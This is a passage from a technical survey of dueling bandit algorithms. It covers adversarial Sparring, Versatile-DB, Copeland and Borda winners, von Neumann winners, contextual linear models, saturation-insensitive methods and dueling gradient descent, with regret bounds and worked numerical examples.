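Sparring can handle this if both sides use an algorithm for adversarial bandits. The standard one, EXP3, gives each option a weight and picks options at random, mostly in proportion to their weights. After each round, it divides the reward by the probability it had of picking that option, and increases the option's weight exponentially in the result. A win by an option picked with probability 0.1 counts as 10, which makes up for the nine rounds in ten when EXP3 picks something else and gets no information about that option. Its regret against any fixed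 option is of order √(KT log K), even if the rewards depend on its earlier choices, as they do in Sparring because the other side responds to them.

The guarantee carries over to duels because the regret splits evenly between the two sides. Suppose the left side picks i, the right side picks j, and k is the option they are compared with. Had the left side picked k, its chance of winning would have been higher by P(k,j) − P(i,j). For the right side, the difference is P(k,i) − P(j,i). Since P(i,j) + P(j,i) = 1, the average of the two is

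[P(k,i) + P(k,j) − 1]/2,

which is the average of k's gaps over i and j. This holds for any preference matrix, so the argument needs neither utilities nor a linear link.

Saha and Gupta (2021), in *Optimal and Efficient Dynamic Regret Algorithms for Non-Stationary Dueling Bandits*, use this split to prove that Sparring with a version of EXP3 has regret of order √(KT), up to logarithmic factors, with high probability and for any sequence of matrices. An earlier algorithm, REX3, has a similar bound on expected regret, but only when preferences come from utilities, which may change over time. *Duelling Bandits with Weak Regret in Adversarial Environments* describes how REX3 draws both options from a single set of weights, then raises the winner's weight and lowers the loser's. *A Relative Exponential Weighing Algorithm for Adversarial Utility-based Dueling Bandits* (2016), which introduced REX3,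 shows that no algorithm can do better than order √(KT) in the worst case.

### Why one consistent winner matters

These bounds compare the learner with a single option over the whole run. The comparison is easy to interpret if the same option is the Condorcet winner in every round, as Akash and colleagues assume. The winner's gaps and the order of the other options may change, but regret against the winner is never negative. Low regret then means the learner nearly always showed options about as good as the winner at the time.

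Low regret may mean very little if the winner changes. Suk and Agarwal (2023), in *When Can We Track Significant Preference Shifts in Dueling Bandits?*, give an example with three options and two preference matrices. In the first matrix, option 1 always beats option 3 and barely beats option 2, and option 2 barely beats option 3. The second matrix reverses all these results. A coin toss selects the matrix in each round, so both options in any duel are equally likely to win, and every fixed option has zero expected regret against every other.

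Dynamic regret, which compares the learner with the current winner in each round, gives a very different result. Options 1 and 3 each have a gap of one half to the winner in about half of the rounds. Option 2 is always nearly as good as the winner, but the learner can't discover this, because the results would look the same if the options had traded places. Suk and Agarwal prove that every algorithm has dynamic regret of at least T/8 in some version of this example.

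Learning is still possible if the winner changes rarely. Saha and Gupta modify EXP3 by giving every option a small share of the total weight after each round, so an option that has long done badly can recover quickly. The dynamic regret against a sequence of winners with S switches is of order √(SKT), up to logarithmic factors, if the learner knows S, and S√(KT) if it does not. *ANACONDA* (Kleine Buening and Saha, 2022) removes the need to know S and obtains regret that grows as √(ST), where S counts only changes of the Condorcet winner.

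Suk and Agarwal go further and count only changes after which every option has accumulated substantial regret. Their algorithm achieves the corresponding regret bound without knowing the number of these changes, but only under strong transitivity and the triangle inequality. These assumptions don't improve the worst-case regret order of √(KT) when preferences are fixed, but they can determine whether the learner can succeed at all when preferences change.

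If no option wins consistently, the learner can also aim for a different kind of winner, such as the von Neumann winner or the Borda winner. Saha and Gupta's bound holds against any fixed mixture of options, including the von Neumann winner of the average matrix. The Borda version has a higher worst-case regret, of order T^(2/3).

### Versatile-DB

An operator often doesn't know whether preferences will stay fixed. Sparring with EXP3 works in both cases, but its regret bound grows like √T even when preferences never change. *Versatile Dueling Bandits* (Saha and Gaillard, 2022) gives one algorithm, Versatile-DB, that achieves the best order of regret in both cases without being told which one applies. Versatile-DB is Sparring with Zimmert and Seldin's Tsallis-INF on both sides. Its analysis replaces the linear link with a much weaker assumption, that a Condorcet winner exists.

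Each side keeps a running total L(i) of the estimated losses of every option. If the option it picked loses, the side adds 1 divided by the probability of having picked that option. It then chooses new probabilities that favour options with low totals, while a penalty called Tsallis entropy keeps it from concentrating on a few options too soon. The result is

p(i) = 4/[η(L(i) − x)]²,

where x is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1, and η is a learning rate that shrinks like 1/√t by round t. The algorithm doesn't need to know T.

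The square in this formula produces the right amount of exploration when preferences are fixed. Once the other side mostly picks the best option, the total for an inferior option i grows faster than the best option's total by about gap(i) per round. By round t, the difference is about gap(i) × t, so p(i) is of order 1/(gap(i)² × t). With a gap of 0.10, p(i) is about one in a hundred at round 10,000. Summing p(i) over all T rounds gives about (log T)/gap(i)² duels with option i, which matches the number needed to rule it out.

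This calculation is only a heuristic, because the loss estimates are too noisy for a proof that relies on them directly. Zimmert and Seldin instead use a self-bounding argument, which combines two facts about the regret R. In outline, with fixed preferences and smaller terms left out, it works as follows:

1. The general analysis limits R to a sum of terms c√(p/t), one for each round t and each inferior option i. Here p is the probability of picking i in that round, and c is a constant. On its own, this gives the adversarial bound, because the values of √p add up to at most √K in each round, and the values of 1/√t add up to about 2√T.
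2. R is also equal to the sum of gap(i) × p over the same rounds and options, since picking an inferior option adds its gap to the regret.
3. Write R as 2R − R, then use the upper limit for 2R and the exact value for the R being subtracted. Each term becomes 2c√(p/t) − gap(i) × p.
4. Whatever the value of p, this term is at most c²/(gap(i) × t). Adding up 1/t over all rounds gives about log T, so R is at most of order Σ log T/gap(i).

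The square-root bound can be reached only if the learner keeps picking inferior options fairly often. But if the gaps of those options stay fixed, picking them that often would add more regret than the first step allows.

For duels, the regrets of the two sides have to be combined before the second step. In the earlier example, X beats Y and Z with probability 0.51 each, and Y beats Z with probability 0.90. If the left side picks Y and the right side picks Z, the left side's regret against X is 0.51 − 0.90 = −0.39, and the right side's is 0.51 − 0.10 = 0.41. The average of the two is 0.01, which is exactly X's gap over each option, though neither regret is close to it alone. Under a linear link, each side's regret already equals the gap of its own option, so Zimmert and Seldin could treat the two sides separately.

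The argument also works when preferences change over time, if the same option stays best throughout and its gap over each rival never falls below some positive minimum. The second step then becomes an inequality in the direction the proof needs, and the regret is still logarithmic. The proof requires a single best option, because an option tied for best has a gap of zero and so contributes nothing to subtract in the third step.

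### What the bounds mean in practice

Saha and Gaillard's stated bounds are 4√(KT) + 1 for any sequence of preferences, and for fixed ones a sum whose main part is (4 log T + 12)/gap for each inferior option. For the original Bradley–Terry example, they give:

| Rounds | Bound for any preferences | Bound for fixed preferences |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 801 | 1,035 |
| 1,000,000 | 8,001 | 1,422 |

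The logarithmic bound is therefore useful only in longer runs. Its coefficient of log T is 84 here, compared with 4.9 in the lower bound from Komiyama and colleagues. Some matrices also allow lower regret than the order Σ log T/gap. In the four-option cycle from the previous section, this sum is 30 log T, while the lower bound is 0.8 log T. Unlike RMED2, Versatile-DB doesn't look for the opponent that rules out each option with the least regret.

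Its main theoretical advantage is that the bound has neither a K² term nor the inverse square of the smallest gap. The earlier bounds that Saha and Gaillard compare each have at least one of these. They also tried the direct approach of dueling all remaining pairs equally often and eliminating any option that clearly loses, but they could not remove an extra factor of K from its bound.

The same proof covers corrupted feedback, where an adversary changes some of the results. If C is the total corruption, the bound increases by only 2C. An earlier method by Agarwal and co-authors had a corruption term of order K²C divided by the smallest gap, which is 160C in the four-option example, leaving out constants.

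These guarantees apply to expected regret. For ordinary bandits, Auer and Chiang proved that no algorithm can achieve both the best logarithmic bound with fixed rewards and the best high-probability bound with adversarial rewards. Saha and Gaillard note that this limit extends to duels.

In simulations with ten options, averaged over 20 runs, Versatile-DB generally had lower regret than RUCB, RMED, Double Thompson Sampling and REX3, although Double Thompson Sampling came close in some cases. It also did best when Saha and Gaillard flipped 20 or 40 percent of the results at random. Flipping results at a constant rate shrinks every gap to 60 or 20 percent of its original size, but it doesn't make preferences change over time. These experiments therefore support using the algorithm with noisy feedback, but they don't test it on shifting preferences.

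## Learning when no option beats all the others

The guarantees for RUCB and RMED assume a Condorcet winner. The earlier cycle has none, because X beats Y with probability 0.6, Y beats Z with 0.7 and Z beats X with 0.8. Suppose we add an option V that loses to each of them with probability 0.9. X, Y and Z are then the Copeland winners, since each beats two of the other three options. V beats none, so a duel between V and any of them adds 2/3 to the Copeland regret.

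After enough duels, every option has clearly lost to at least one other, and RUCB has no possible winners left. It then picks the first option at random and duels it against the opponent that seems most likely to beat it. V appears in a quarter of the rounds, so regret grows by about 1/6 per round for as long as the learner runs.

RMED instead keeps switching leaders. It tests the most likely winner against the option that beats it, which adds evidence against that leader until another option replaces it. The scores of X, Y and Z all keep rising, so V's score never stays high enough to exclude V. By RMED's rules, V would appear in about one round in 25.

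Experiments show the same failure. When Zoghi and colleagues ran RUCB on five rankers with no Condorcet winner, its regret grew in proportion to T. Komiyama and colleagues found that RMED1 also had high regret on such sets.

### Copeland Confidence Bound

Zoghi and colleagues adapted RUCB to look for a Copeland winner. Their algorithm, Copeland Confidence Bound (CCB), computes RUCB's optimistic value for each pair and also a pessimistic value, which subtracts the confidence radius from the win rate. In outline, each round has three steps:

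1. Count how many opponents each option could beat according to the optimistic values, and pick the first option from those with the highest count.
2. Leave out every opponent that already clearly beats the first option, meaning that its pessimistic value is above one half.
3. From the remaining options, including the first option itself, pick the one with the highest optimistic value against the first.

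Suppose the learner has clear results for every pair in the example and picks X. RUCB would duel X against Z, which has the best record against X. CCB leaves Z out because another duel between X and Z would reveal little. Double Thompson Sampling leaves out options that clearly beat the first pick for the same reason. In CCB, Y and V both have optimistic values below one half against X, so X duels itself and adds no regret.

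Like RUCB, CCB has to keep repeating old duels as log t grows. If it tested each inferior option against all K − 1 opponents, the regret could grow as K² log T. But an option that loses to more opponents than the Copeland winners do can't be one of them. Each winner in the example loses to one option, so confirming that V loses to two is enough to rule it out. CCB keeps a shortlist of strong opponents for each option and often draws the opponent from it. Once the shortlists are complete, the regret grows only as K log T if there are few Copeland winners and each has few losses.

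To build the shortlists, the learner has to explore on the order of K² pairs, which adds a K² term to the regret bound. This term doesn't grow with T, but it can be the largest term in the bound for any realistic number of rounds. Zoghi and colleagues mention that the search engine Bing runs 200 experiments at a time. With 200 options, K log T exceeds K² only after about 10^87 rounds, ignoring constants.

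A second algorithm, Scalable Copeland Bandits, is designed for large collections of options. It treats the search as an ordinary bandit problem in which an option earns a reward of 1 if it beats a randomly drawn opponent. To determine each reward, the learner repeats the duel until the result is clear. With K options and T duels, the regret is of order K log K log T if the winners lose to few other options.

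The method avoids the K² term because few options can have nearly as many wins as the best. Suppose each of m options loses to at most d others. Each of the m(m − 1)/2 pairs among them produces one loss, so m(m − 1)/2 is at most md, and m is at most 2d + 1. The learner can therefore rule out most options after trying a few random opponents, but it may spend a long time on a close match between two poor options. In a simulation with 500 options, Scalable Copeland Bandits had much lower regret than CCB, though CCB did better with five options.

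### What the learner has to verify

Komiyama and colleagues showed that before any learner can settle on a Copeland winner, it needs about log T units of evidence against each alternative preference matrix in which that choice would be wrong. The same requirement holds in the Condorcet case.

To settle on X in the example, the learner has to confirm that X beats Y, that X beats V and that Y beats Z. The last result matters because Z would otherwise beat every other option. The learner doesn't need to confirm that Z beats X, because if that result were wrong, X would be a stronger choice. Duels among X, Y and Z have no Copeland regret, so only the duels between X and V add any. Each adds 2/3 and provides about 0.37 units of evidence, so the lowest achievable regret is about 1.8 log T.

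Verification can be much harder when the learner can't assume that a Condorcet winner exists. Komiyama and colleagues return to the matrix in which option 1 beats each of three others with probability 0.6, and the others beat each other in a cycle with probability 0.9. A learner that knows there is a Condorcet winner can rule out the other three by their heavy losses to each other, which leaves option 1. A learner without that knowledge also has to check option 1's narrow wins, because if option 1 actually lost to all three, they would be the Copeland winners. Checking those wins takes many more duels. For this matrix, the lower bound on Copeland regret is about 11 log T with the assumption and 55 log T without it.

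The CW-RMED algorithm uses the results to calculate how often each pair should duel to provide enough evidence with the least regret, then plays the pairs that have dueled less often than that. If the best allocation of duels is unique, its regret matches the lower bound as T grows. However, the number of alternatives it must consider grows exponentially with K. A faster version, ECW-RMED, confirms each of the chosen option's wins separately and checks that no other option has fewer losses.

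For random sets of 16 Microsoft rankers, the average coefficient of log T is 670 in the lower bound, 730 in the bound for ECW-RMED and 880,000 in the bound for CCB. The two algorithms differed far less in measured regret. On a set of 16 rankers without a Condorcet winner, ECW-RMED had a little less than a third of CCB's regret.

### Other winning sets

Voting theory defines other sets of winners that always exist. The top cycle is the smallest group whose members all beat every option outside it. The uncovered set leaves out an option if another option beats both it and everything it beats. The Banks set is defined using chains in which each option beats all those below it. An option belongs to the set if it heads a chain and no other option beats every member of that chain.

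Ramamohan, Rajkumar and Agarwal (2016), in *Dueling Bandits*, give a family of upper-confidence-bound algorithms for these three sets and the Copeland winners. Their regret is logarithmic in T, but Busa-Fekete and colleagues report a worst-case bound of order K² log T. In the example, all of these sets consist of X, Y and Z. In larger collections, the top cycle can include options that lose to most of the others, so low regret against it may be of little use to an operator.

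### Borda winners and random opponents

A learner can find the Borda winner with an ordinary bandit algorithm. Each time the algorithm picks an option, the learner duels it against a random opponent, so the option's average reward is its Borda score.

This works well for identification. The number of duels needed is about log(1/δ) times the sum of 1/gap², where each gap is now a difference in Borda scores. Jamieson and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do much better without further assumptions, even if it chooses opponents more carefully.

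The learner can need fewer duels when a few opponents account for most of the difference between two options' Borda scores. The same difference can arise because one option does much better against a single opponent or slightly better against all of them. In an example where the learner knows the pattern but not which option is which, Jamieson and colleagues show that about K log K duels are enough in the first case, while the second requires on the order of K². In two web search datasets, comparisons with a few well-chosen opponents usually showed which option had the higher score. Their algorithm uses this pattern, but the operator has to specify how many opponents to rely on.

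Regret is harder to keep low because the random opponent also counts toward it. In an ordinary bandit, testing a nearly best option adds little regret. Here, each test also includes an opponent that is mediocre on average, so the regret per test stays roughly constant however good the tested option is. The total regret is therefore of order K/Δ² instead of K/Δ, where Δ is the Borda winner's lead.

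### Why Borda regret grows as T^(2/3)

Suppose the learner spends m rounds on random duels and then commits to the option that did best. These rounds add regret proportional to m and let the learner detect differences in Borda score down to about √(K/m). The learner may therefore lose about √(K/m) in each remaining round, so the total regret over T rounds is at most about m + T√(K/m). This bound is smallest when m is of order K^(1/3) T^(2/3), and it is then of the same order.

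In *Adversarial Dueling Bandits*, Saha, Koren and Mansour (2020) prove that no algorithm can improve on this order in the worst case. They divide the options into a good half and a bad half. Options in the same half are evenly matched, and good options beat bad ones with probability 0.9. One good option, chosen at random, instead beats the bad ones with probability 0.9 + ε, which makes it the Borda winner.

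Duels within either half give no information about which option is the winner, so the learner has to duel good options against bad ones. Each of these duels adds about 0.2 to the regret, because a bad option's Borda score is about 0.4 below a good one's, and finding the winner takes on the order of K/ε² of them. A learner that doesn't find the winner adds regret proportional to ε in every round, for a total proportional to εT. With ε = (K/T)^(1/3), the regret is of order K^(1/3) T^(2/3) in either case.

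The preferences in this construction never change, so the high regret comes from the Borda objective, not from an adversary. *Borda Regret Minimization for Generalized Linear Dueling Bandits* (2023) also proves a T^(2/3) lower bound for fixed preferences, in a model where the options are described by features. An operator could reasonably object that the example penalises the learner for something users barely notice. Every good option wins at least half the time against every other option, so each one is a von Neumann winner.

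Saha and colleagues also give an algorithm, Dueling-EXP3, that nearly matches the lower bound even when preferences change arbitrarily. It draws both options independently from the same probabilities q. If i is drawn first and beats j, the algorithm adds 1/(K × q(i) × q(j)) to i's estimated total. With four options, q(i) = 0.5 and q(j) = 0.1, the win counts as 5. Dividing by q(j) corrects for how often each opponent appears, so each round's estimate equals, on average, i's chance of beating a uniformly drawn opponent. As in EXP3, each option's weight grows exponentially with its estimated total.

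Wins over rarely drawn opponents produce very large values, which makes the estimates noisy. The algorithm limits this noise by making a fraction γ of its draws uniformly at random. These draws add regret of order γT. The noise term in the proof is of order K/γ per round, compared with K for ordinary EXP3. The best trade-off is γ = (K log K/T)^(1/3), which is about 1.8 percent for four options and a million rounds. The regret bound is then 6(K log K)^(1/3) T^(2/3), or about 106,000. Versatile-DB's bound for a consistent Condorcet winner was 8,001, although the two bounds measure different kinds of regret.

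Regret can be lower if one option's average Borda score up to each round always exceeds every other option's by at least Δ. Saha and colleagues propose dueling random pairs until one option is clearly ahead, then dueling that option against itself. The regret is then of order (K/Δ²) log T. Dropping options early does not help here, as it does in most elimination algorithms, because measuring the remaining options' scores still requires random opponents.

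### Approaching a von Neumann winner

A von Neumann winner may be a mixture of options, so the learner has to find which options to include and in what proportions. Dudík and colleagues do this with Sparring, treating its left and right bandit algorithms as the two players in the zero-sum game that defines the von Neumann winner.

Suppose that, after many rounds, neither side could have gained more than ε per round by always playing some single option instead. The left side's average mixture is then close to a von Neumann winner, for the following reasons:

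1. Any mixture is exactly even against itself, so at least one of its options is at least even against it. Some single option would therefore have earned the left side at least zero against the right side's average mixture.
2. The left side did at most ε worse than that option, so its average gain was at least −ε. The right side's average gain was therefore at most ε.
3. No single option would have earned the right side more than ε above its actual gain. So no option has a gap of more than 2ε over the left side's average mixture.

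In the example with X, Y, Z and V, the average mixture approaches probabilities of 1/3, 1/2, 1/6 and 0, but the mixtures in individual rounds may keep changing. If the left side plays X more often, Z becomes a better choice for the right side, which in turn makes Y a better choice for the left. After the experiment, an operator should therefore use the average over all rounds.

Sparring keeps its √(KT) regret bound here if it uses algorithms designed for changing rewards. The learner avoids the T^(2/3) rate because it only needs to do well against the options the other side plays, so it doesn't have to measure how options do against poor opponents.

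Dudík and colleagues developed the method for choosing among decision rules, each of which picks one of K options based on information such as the user's query. Its regret grows only with the square root of the logarithm of the number of rules, but it must store and update a weight for each rule, which is impractical when there are very many. Dudík and colleagues also give two alternatives that first duel random pairs and then use a standard classification algorithm to compute a good mixture. These avoid listing all the rules, but their regret grows as T^(2/3), and the number of calls to the classification algorithm grows as T^(4/3).

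Regret can be lower when the von Neumann winner mixes only a few options. *Instance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Learning Two-Player Zero-Sum Games with Bandit Feedback* (2025) describes a result by Balsubramani and co-authors in which regret is of order √(sT), apart from terms that depend on the preference matrix, when the von Neumann winner is unique and uses s options. With K = 136 rankers and s = 3, √(sT) is about 6.7 times smaller than √(KT). The cycles in the Microsoft data were about this small, but the omitted terms could cancel much of the advantage in a short run.

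### What each target costs

The table compares the main regret bounds, leaving out constants and minor logarithmic factors. Δ is the smallest relevant gap for each target, and s is the number of options in the von Neumann mixture.

| Target | Assumption about preferences | Fixed preferences, large T | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condorcet winner | one option beats all others | (K/Δ) log T | √(KT) |
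| Copeland winner | no ties | (K/Δ²) log T | proportional to T |
| Borda winner | none | (K/Δ²) log T | K^(1/3) T^(2/3) |
| Von Neumann winner | none | √(sT) | √(KT) |

The logarithmic Copeland bound requires that there be few Copeland winners and that each lose to few other options. The logarithmic Borda bound requires a single Borda winner, and the √(sT) bound requires a unique winning mixture. The worst-case bounds for the Borda and von Neumann winners also hold when preferences change between rounds. The worst-case bound for the Condorcet winner holds in that setting only if the same option is the Condorcet winner in every round, as Akash and colleagues assume.

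The Copeland winner has the weakest worst-case guarantee because a tiny gap can decide which option wins. If the gap is too small to detect in T rounds, the learner may choose the wrong option throughout, and its regret per round doesn't shrink with the gap. Saha and colleagues point out that the Copeland winner isn't learnable without an assumption about gaps.

An operator who is unsure whether a Condorcet winner exists can aim for a Copeland winner, since a Condorcet winner is always the Copeland winner too. However, this can increase regret when a Condorcet winner does exist. In experiments by Komiyama and colleagues, RMED1, which assumes a Condorcet winner, had lower regret than ECW-RMED, which seeks a Copeland winner, on Microsoft rankers with a Condorcet winner, and much higher regret on those without one.

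## Options described by features or lying in a continuous space

The algorithms described so far keep a record for every pair of options, or at least for every option. With 10,000 options there are about 50 million pairs, so a run of a million rounds would leave most pairs uncompared. If the options form a continuum, such as all the ways to weight the signals in a ranking formula, the learner can't try them all. It can still learn if one duel provides information about other pairs, which requires an assumption about how the options are related.

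### Scores that depend on features

The most common assumption is that d numbers, called features, describe each option, and that the option's score is a weighted sum of them. If x is the list of features and θ is the list of weights, the score is θ·x, and x beats y with probability

P(x,y) = σ(θ·x − θ·y), where σ is the logistic curve.

In the Bradley–Terry model with weights e^(θ·x), the learner knows each option's d features x but not θ, so it has d numbers to estimate, however many options there are. If two documents differ only in freshness, a duel between them shows how much users care about freshness, which helps predict the result for every other pair.

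Features can also describe the context, such as the user or the query. The learner then receives a new list of features for each option in every round, and the best option can change while θ stays the same. A feature that describes only the user has the same value for both options, so it cancels out of the difference. Context therefore affects the comparison only through features that combine the user and the option, such as whether a document is in the user's language. Dudík and colleagues handle context without assuming scores, but their guarantee is relative to a given collection of decision rules.

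Papers on this problem usually measure regret as the best score available in a round minus the average score of the two options shown. If scores cover a small range, this regret differs from the average gap in winning probability only by a constant factor. Over a wide range it can be much larger, because a gap in winning probability never exceeds one half.

### Choosing a promising and informative pair

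Saha and Gopalan (2020), in *Regret Minimization in Stochastic Contextual Dueling Bandits*, propose an algorithm called Maximum-Informative-Pair, which later papers usually cite from a 2021 paper by Saha. It has five steps, and the learner repeats the last four in every round after the first step:

1. Duel random pairs for a while, so that the differences between the options shown cover every direction in feature space.
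2. Estimate θ by maximum likelihood, which means finding the weights θ̂ that make the observed results most probable.
3. Calculate how far the estimated score difference could be off for each pair.
4. Call an option promising if its estimated advantage over each other option, plus the uncertainty for that pair, is above zero.
5. Duel the two promising options with the largest uncertainty between them.

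The uncertainty in step 3 comes from a d × d matrix V, the sum of (x − y)(x − y)ᵀ over all past duels. It records how thoroughly the learner has explored each direction. With high probability, the true θ lies in the confidence ellipsoid

(θ − θ̂)ᵀ V (θ − θ̂) ≤ η²,

which is narrow in well-explored directions and wide in the others. The estimated score difference between x and y is then off by at most

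u(x,y) = η √((x − y)ᵀ V⁻¹ (x − y)).

Suppose each document has two features, relevance and freshness, and the learner has estimated their weights as 1 and 0.2. Past duels mostly compared documents that differed in relevance, so V is diagonal with entries 100 for relevance and 4 for freshness. For simplicity, let η = 1.

| Option | Relevance | Freshness | Estimated score |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.84 |
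| F | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.82 |
| G | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.81 |
| H | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.20 |

H is 0.64 behind E with an uncertainty of only 0.17, so the promising options are E, F and G. The uncertainty is 0.20 between E and F, 0.15 between F and G, and 0.05 between E and G, so the learner duels E against F, the most uncertain pair. They differ mainly in freshness, whose weight is the least certain, and the result will also reduce the uncertainty between F and G.

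The regret bound follows from the way the learner picks the pair:

1. The best option is promising, since its true advantage over every other option is at least zero and u covers the error in the estimate.
2. If another option x is promising, its estimated score is at most u below that of the best option. The estimate may be off by another u, so x's true score is at most 2u below the best.
3. The learner picks the promising pair with the largest u, so neither option in the duel is more than twice that u below the best.
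4. Each duel reduces the uncertainty in its own direction. There are only d directions, so the values of u add up to about η√(dT) over T rounds.

Since η is of order √d, the regret is of order d√T, up to logarithmic factors and a constant that depends on the link. This bound doesn't depend on K, the number of options. For a fixed collection, the usual bound is √(KT), so features improve the worst-case guarantee only when K is larger than d².

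Saha and Gopalan's second algorithm has regret of order √(dT log K), which is lower than the first's unless K is around 2^d or more. It sorts past duels into groups so that the results within each group are independent, which allows narrower confidence intervals. They also prove a lower bound of order √(dT) by using an ordinary bandit to simulate duels. The simulation works because, if each reward is a score plus Gumbel noise, the higher of two rewards comes from x with exactly the logistic probability above.

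Bengs, Saha and Hüllermeier (2022), in *Stochastic Contextual Dueling Bandits under Linear Stochastic Transitivity Models*, prove that the √(dT) lower bound also holds for weak regret. This is consistent with the bounded weak regret of Winner Stays, because that bound depends on a fixed smallest gap, while the lower bound allows smaller gaps for longer runs.

Their own algorithm, CoLSTIM, also has regret of order d√T up to logarithms, and it works with other known links, such as the one from normally distributed noise. It picks the first option by adding random noise to each estimated score, with more noise where the score is less certain, and taking the highest. The opponent is the option with the highest optimistic estimate of its advantage over the first.

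In simulations with 50 options and ten features, CoLSTIM had the lowest regret in every setting, even when it assumed the wrong noise distribution. Maximum-Informative-Pair did only slightly better than choosing pairs at random. Saha and Gopalan had found it clearly better than RUCB and Self-Sparring, but they didn't report their parameter settings, so Bengs and colleagues had to choose their own, which makes the regret results harder to interpret than the running times. CoLSTIM took about 7 seconds per run to choose pairs, while Maximum-Informative-Pair took about 160 because it has to examine every pair. Double Thompson Sampling was hardly better than random, as expected, because the features change every round and an option's past record no longer describes it.

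### When the result is almost certain

The constant left out of the d√T bound can be enormous. It comes from the slope of the logistic curve, which determines how much a duel reveals about the score difference:

| Score difference | Winning probability | Slope | Duels needed, relative to an even match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.105 | 2.4 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.0066 | 38 |
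| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.000045 | 5,500 |

The last column compares how many duels it takes to estimate the difference to a given precision. When one option almost always wins, the learner can tell which is better but not by how much, which researchers call saturation.

Let κ be 1 divided by the smallest possible slope. If scores range from −B to B, κ is about e^(2B), or 22,000 for B = 5. The bounds for Maximum-Informative-Pair and CoLSTIM are proportional to κ because their proofs use the smallest slope for every duel. With B = 5, d = 10 features and T = 1 million rounds, κd√T is about 220 million. The regret can't exceed 10 per round, or 10 million in total, so the bound is useless in this case.

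A learner that is doing well rarely shows such lopsided pairs. Once both options are nearly the best, their scores are close together and the slope is near 1/4, whatever the range of scores. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Saturation-Insensitive Dueling Bandits with General Function Approximation*, base their algorithm SI-CDB on this observation. It can use any given class of score functions, linear or not. Each round has three steps:

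1. Find the score function r₁ that best fits the past results, and pick the option a with the highest score under r₁.
2. Collect all the functions in the class that fit the past results nearly as well as r₁.
3. Choose an opponent b and a function r from this collection together, so as to maximise r₁(b) plus twice the amount by which r puts b's advantage over a above r₁'s estimate.

The first term in step 3 favours a strong opponent. The second favours an opponent whose comparison with a is still uncertain.

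Zhang and colleagues measure regret as the sum of the two options' shortfalls. They show that each round's regret is at most r₁'s error in the score difference between a and b plus twice r's error in the same difference. The learner therefore needs accurate estimates only for the pairs it shows. The proof then uses a threshold c to divide the rounds into two groups.

If both errors are at most c, the regret is at most 3c. Neither option is then far below the best, so their true scores differ by at most 3c and the slope stays well away from zero. These rounds produce regret of order √T without the exponential factor. If an error exceeds c, the duel may be saturated, but even a saturated duel provides a little evidence against a wrong function. Since the learner only uses functions that fit the past results, the number of such rounds grows only logarithmically with T, though it can be exponential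 in B.

The proof relies on counting the regret of both options. Under weak regret, a learner could keep pairing the best option with terrible ones and incur no regret, while learning almost nothing from the results.

The guarantee assumes the Bradley–Terry link, scores between −B and B, a finite set of options, and a class that contains the true score function. It also assumes that the learner solves the optimisation problems in steps 1 and 3 exactly, which is rarely possible with a neural network.

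For linear scores, the regret is of order d√(BT) + d²B²κ², up to logarithms. The exponential factor κ now appears only in the second term, which hardly grows with T. For ten features and B = 5, that term is about 10^12, and the first term reaches that size only after about 3 × 10^21 rounds. With B = 1, the second term is about 9,000, and the first exceeds it within a million rounds. Di and co-authors had already removed κ from the leading term for linear scores in 2025, with an algorithm designed for corrupted feedback, so the main advance here is the extension to other score functions.

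*On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits* (Ben Yahmed, Abeille and Calauzènes, 2026), published in the same month, gives a similar result for a set of options that doesn't change with context. Its algorithm, GINOP, picks both options together by maximising the sum of their estimated scores plus a bonus. The bonus is the largest disagreement among plausible score functions about the difference between the two options' scores. It is zero when an option is compared with itself, so the learner avoids self-comparisons until it has learned enough. For linear scores, the regret is of order d√T + κd³. In the example with B = 5, the second term is about 22 million, far smaller than the corresponding term for SI-CDB.

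Ben Yahmed and colleagues conclude that learning from duels can be as efficient as learning from scores. This is true of the leading term of their bound, which has the same order as the bound for direct rewards, but the other term may dominate in a short run.

### Neural networks as score functions

*Neural Dueling Bandits* (2024) replaces the weighted sum with a neural network that estimates each option's score. The learner first picks the option with the highest estimate, then chooses the opponent optimistically, so it compares only K − 1 pairs in each round instead of all of them. According to Ben Yahmed and colleagues, the regret bound for very wide networks is of order κd̃√T, which still has κ in the leading term. Here d̃ is an "effective dimension" that plays the role of the number of features.

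Ben Yahmed and colleagues tested two versions of this method, one with confidence bounds and one with Thompson sampling, on a cosine-shaped score function with 30 options. GINOP had lower regret than both over 2,000 rounds, averaged over 20 runs. It also beat Maximum-Informative-Pair and CoLSTIM on linear scores with ten features. These runs are too short for the theory to explain the results, because κ is at least 4, which makes the term κd³ at least 4,000 in the linear test, before constants. Still, the experiments suggest that choosing the two options together works well in practice.

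### Moving uphill one duel at a time

In a continuous space, searching for the best pair in every round can be very slow. A faster approach is to keep one current point and improve it in small steps, as Yue and Joachims did in 2009 with Dueling Bandit Gradient Descent. The learner picks a random direction and duels the current point against a point δ away in that direction. If the new point wins, the learner moves a smaller step towards it. Otherwise, the learner stays at the current point.

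The result of a single comparison is nearly random, but a point with higher utility than the current one wins slightly more often than a point with lower utility. On average, the steps therefore follow the gradient, the direction in which the chance of winning rises fastest. The method assumes that the hidden utility is concave, so there is only one peak.

If δ is small, the two points are almost equally good and the result of comparing them is mostly noise, which adds regret of order √T/δ. If δ is large, the learner keeps showing points away from its current best and estimates the slope less accurately, which adds regret of order δT. Balancing the two terms gives δ of order T^(−1/4) and regret of order T^(3/4). At this rate, halving the average regret per round takes 16 times as many rounds.

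The algorithm improved slowly in simulations with 50 dimensions. Its average regret at the best step size ranged from 0.30 to 0.76 across five utility functions, compared with about 1 for a random point. A similar method that observed the exact winning probabilities performed about the same, and one version of it did worse on three of the five functions, so seeing only the winner was not the main obstacle. Yue and Joachims also simulated web search with 367 features per document, and the quality of the final ranking varied little across a wide range of step sizes.

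Lu, Jadav and colleagues (2026), in *Online Convex Optimization with Dueling Feedback*, extend the approach to losses that change arbitrarily from round to round, as long as an adversary fixes them in advance. Each loss is convex, so it has no separate valleys in which the learner could get stuck. The learner duels two points on opposite sides of the current one, at w + δU and w − δU, where U is a random direction. If o is +1 when the first point wins and −1 when it loses, the estimated gradient of the loss is

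−(d / 2sδ) × o × U,

where s is the slope of the link at zero, which the learner must know. It can then pass this estimate to a standard gradient method.

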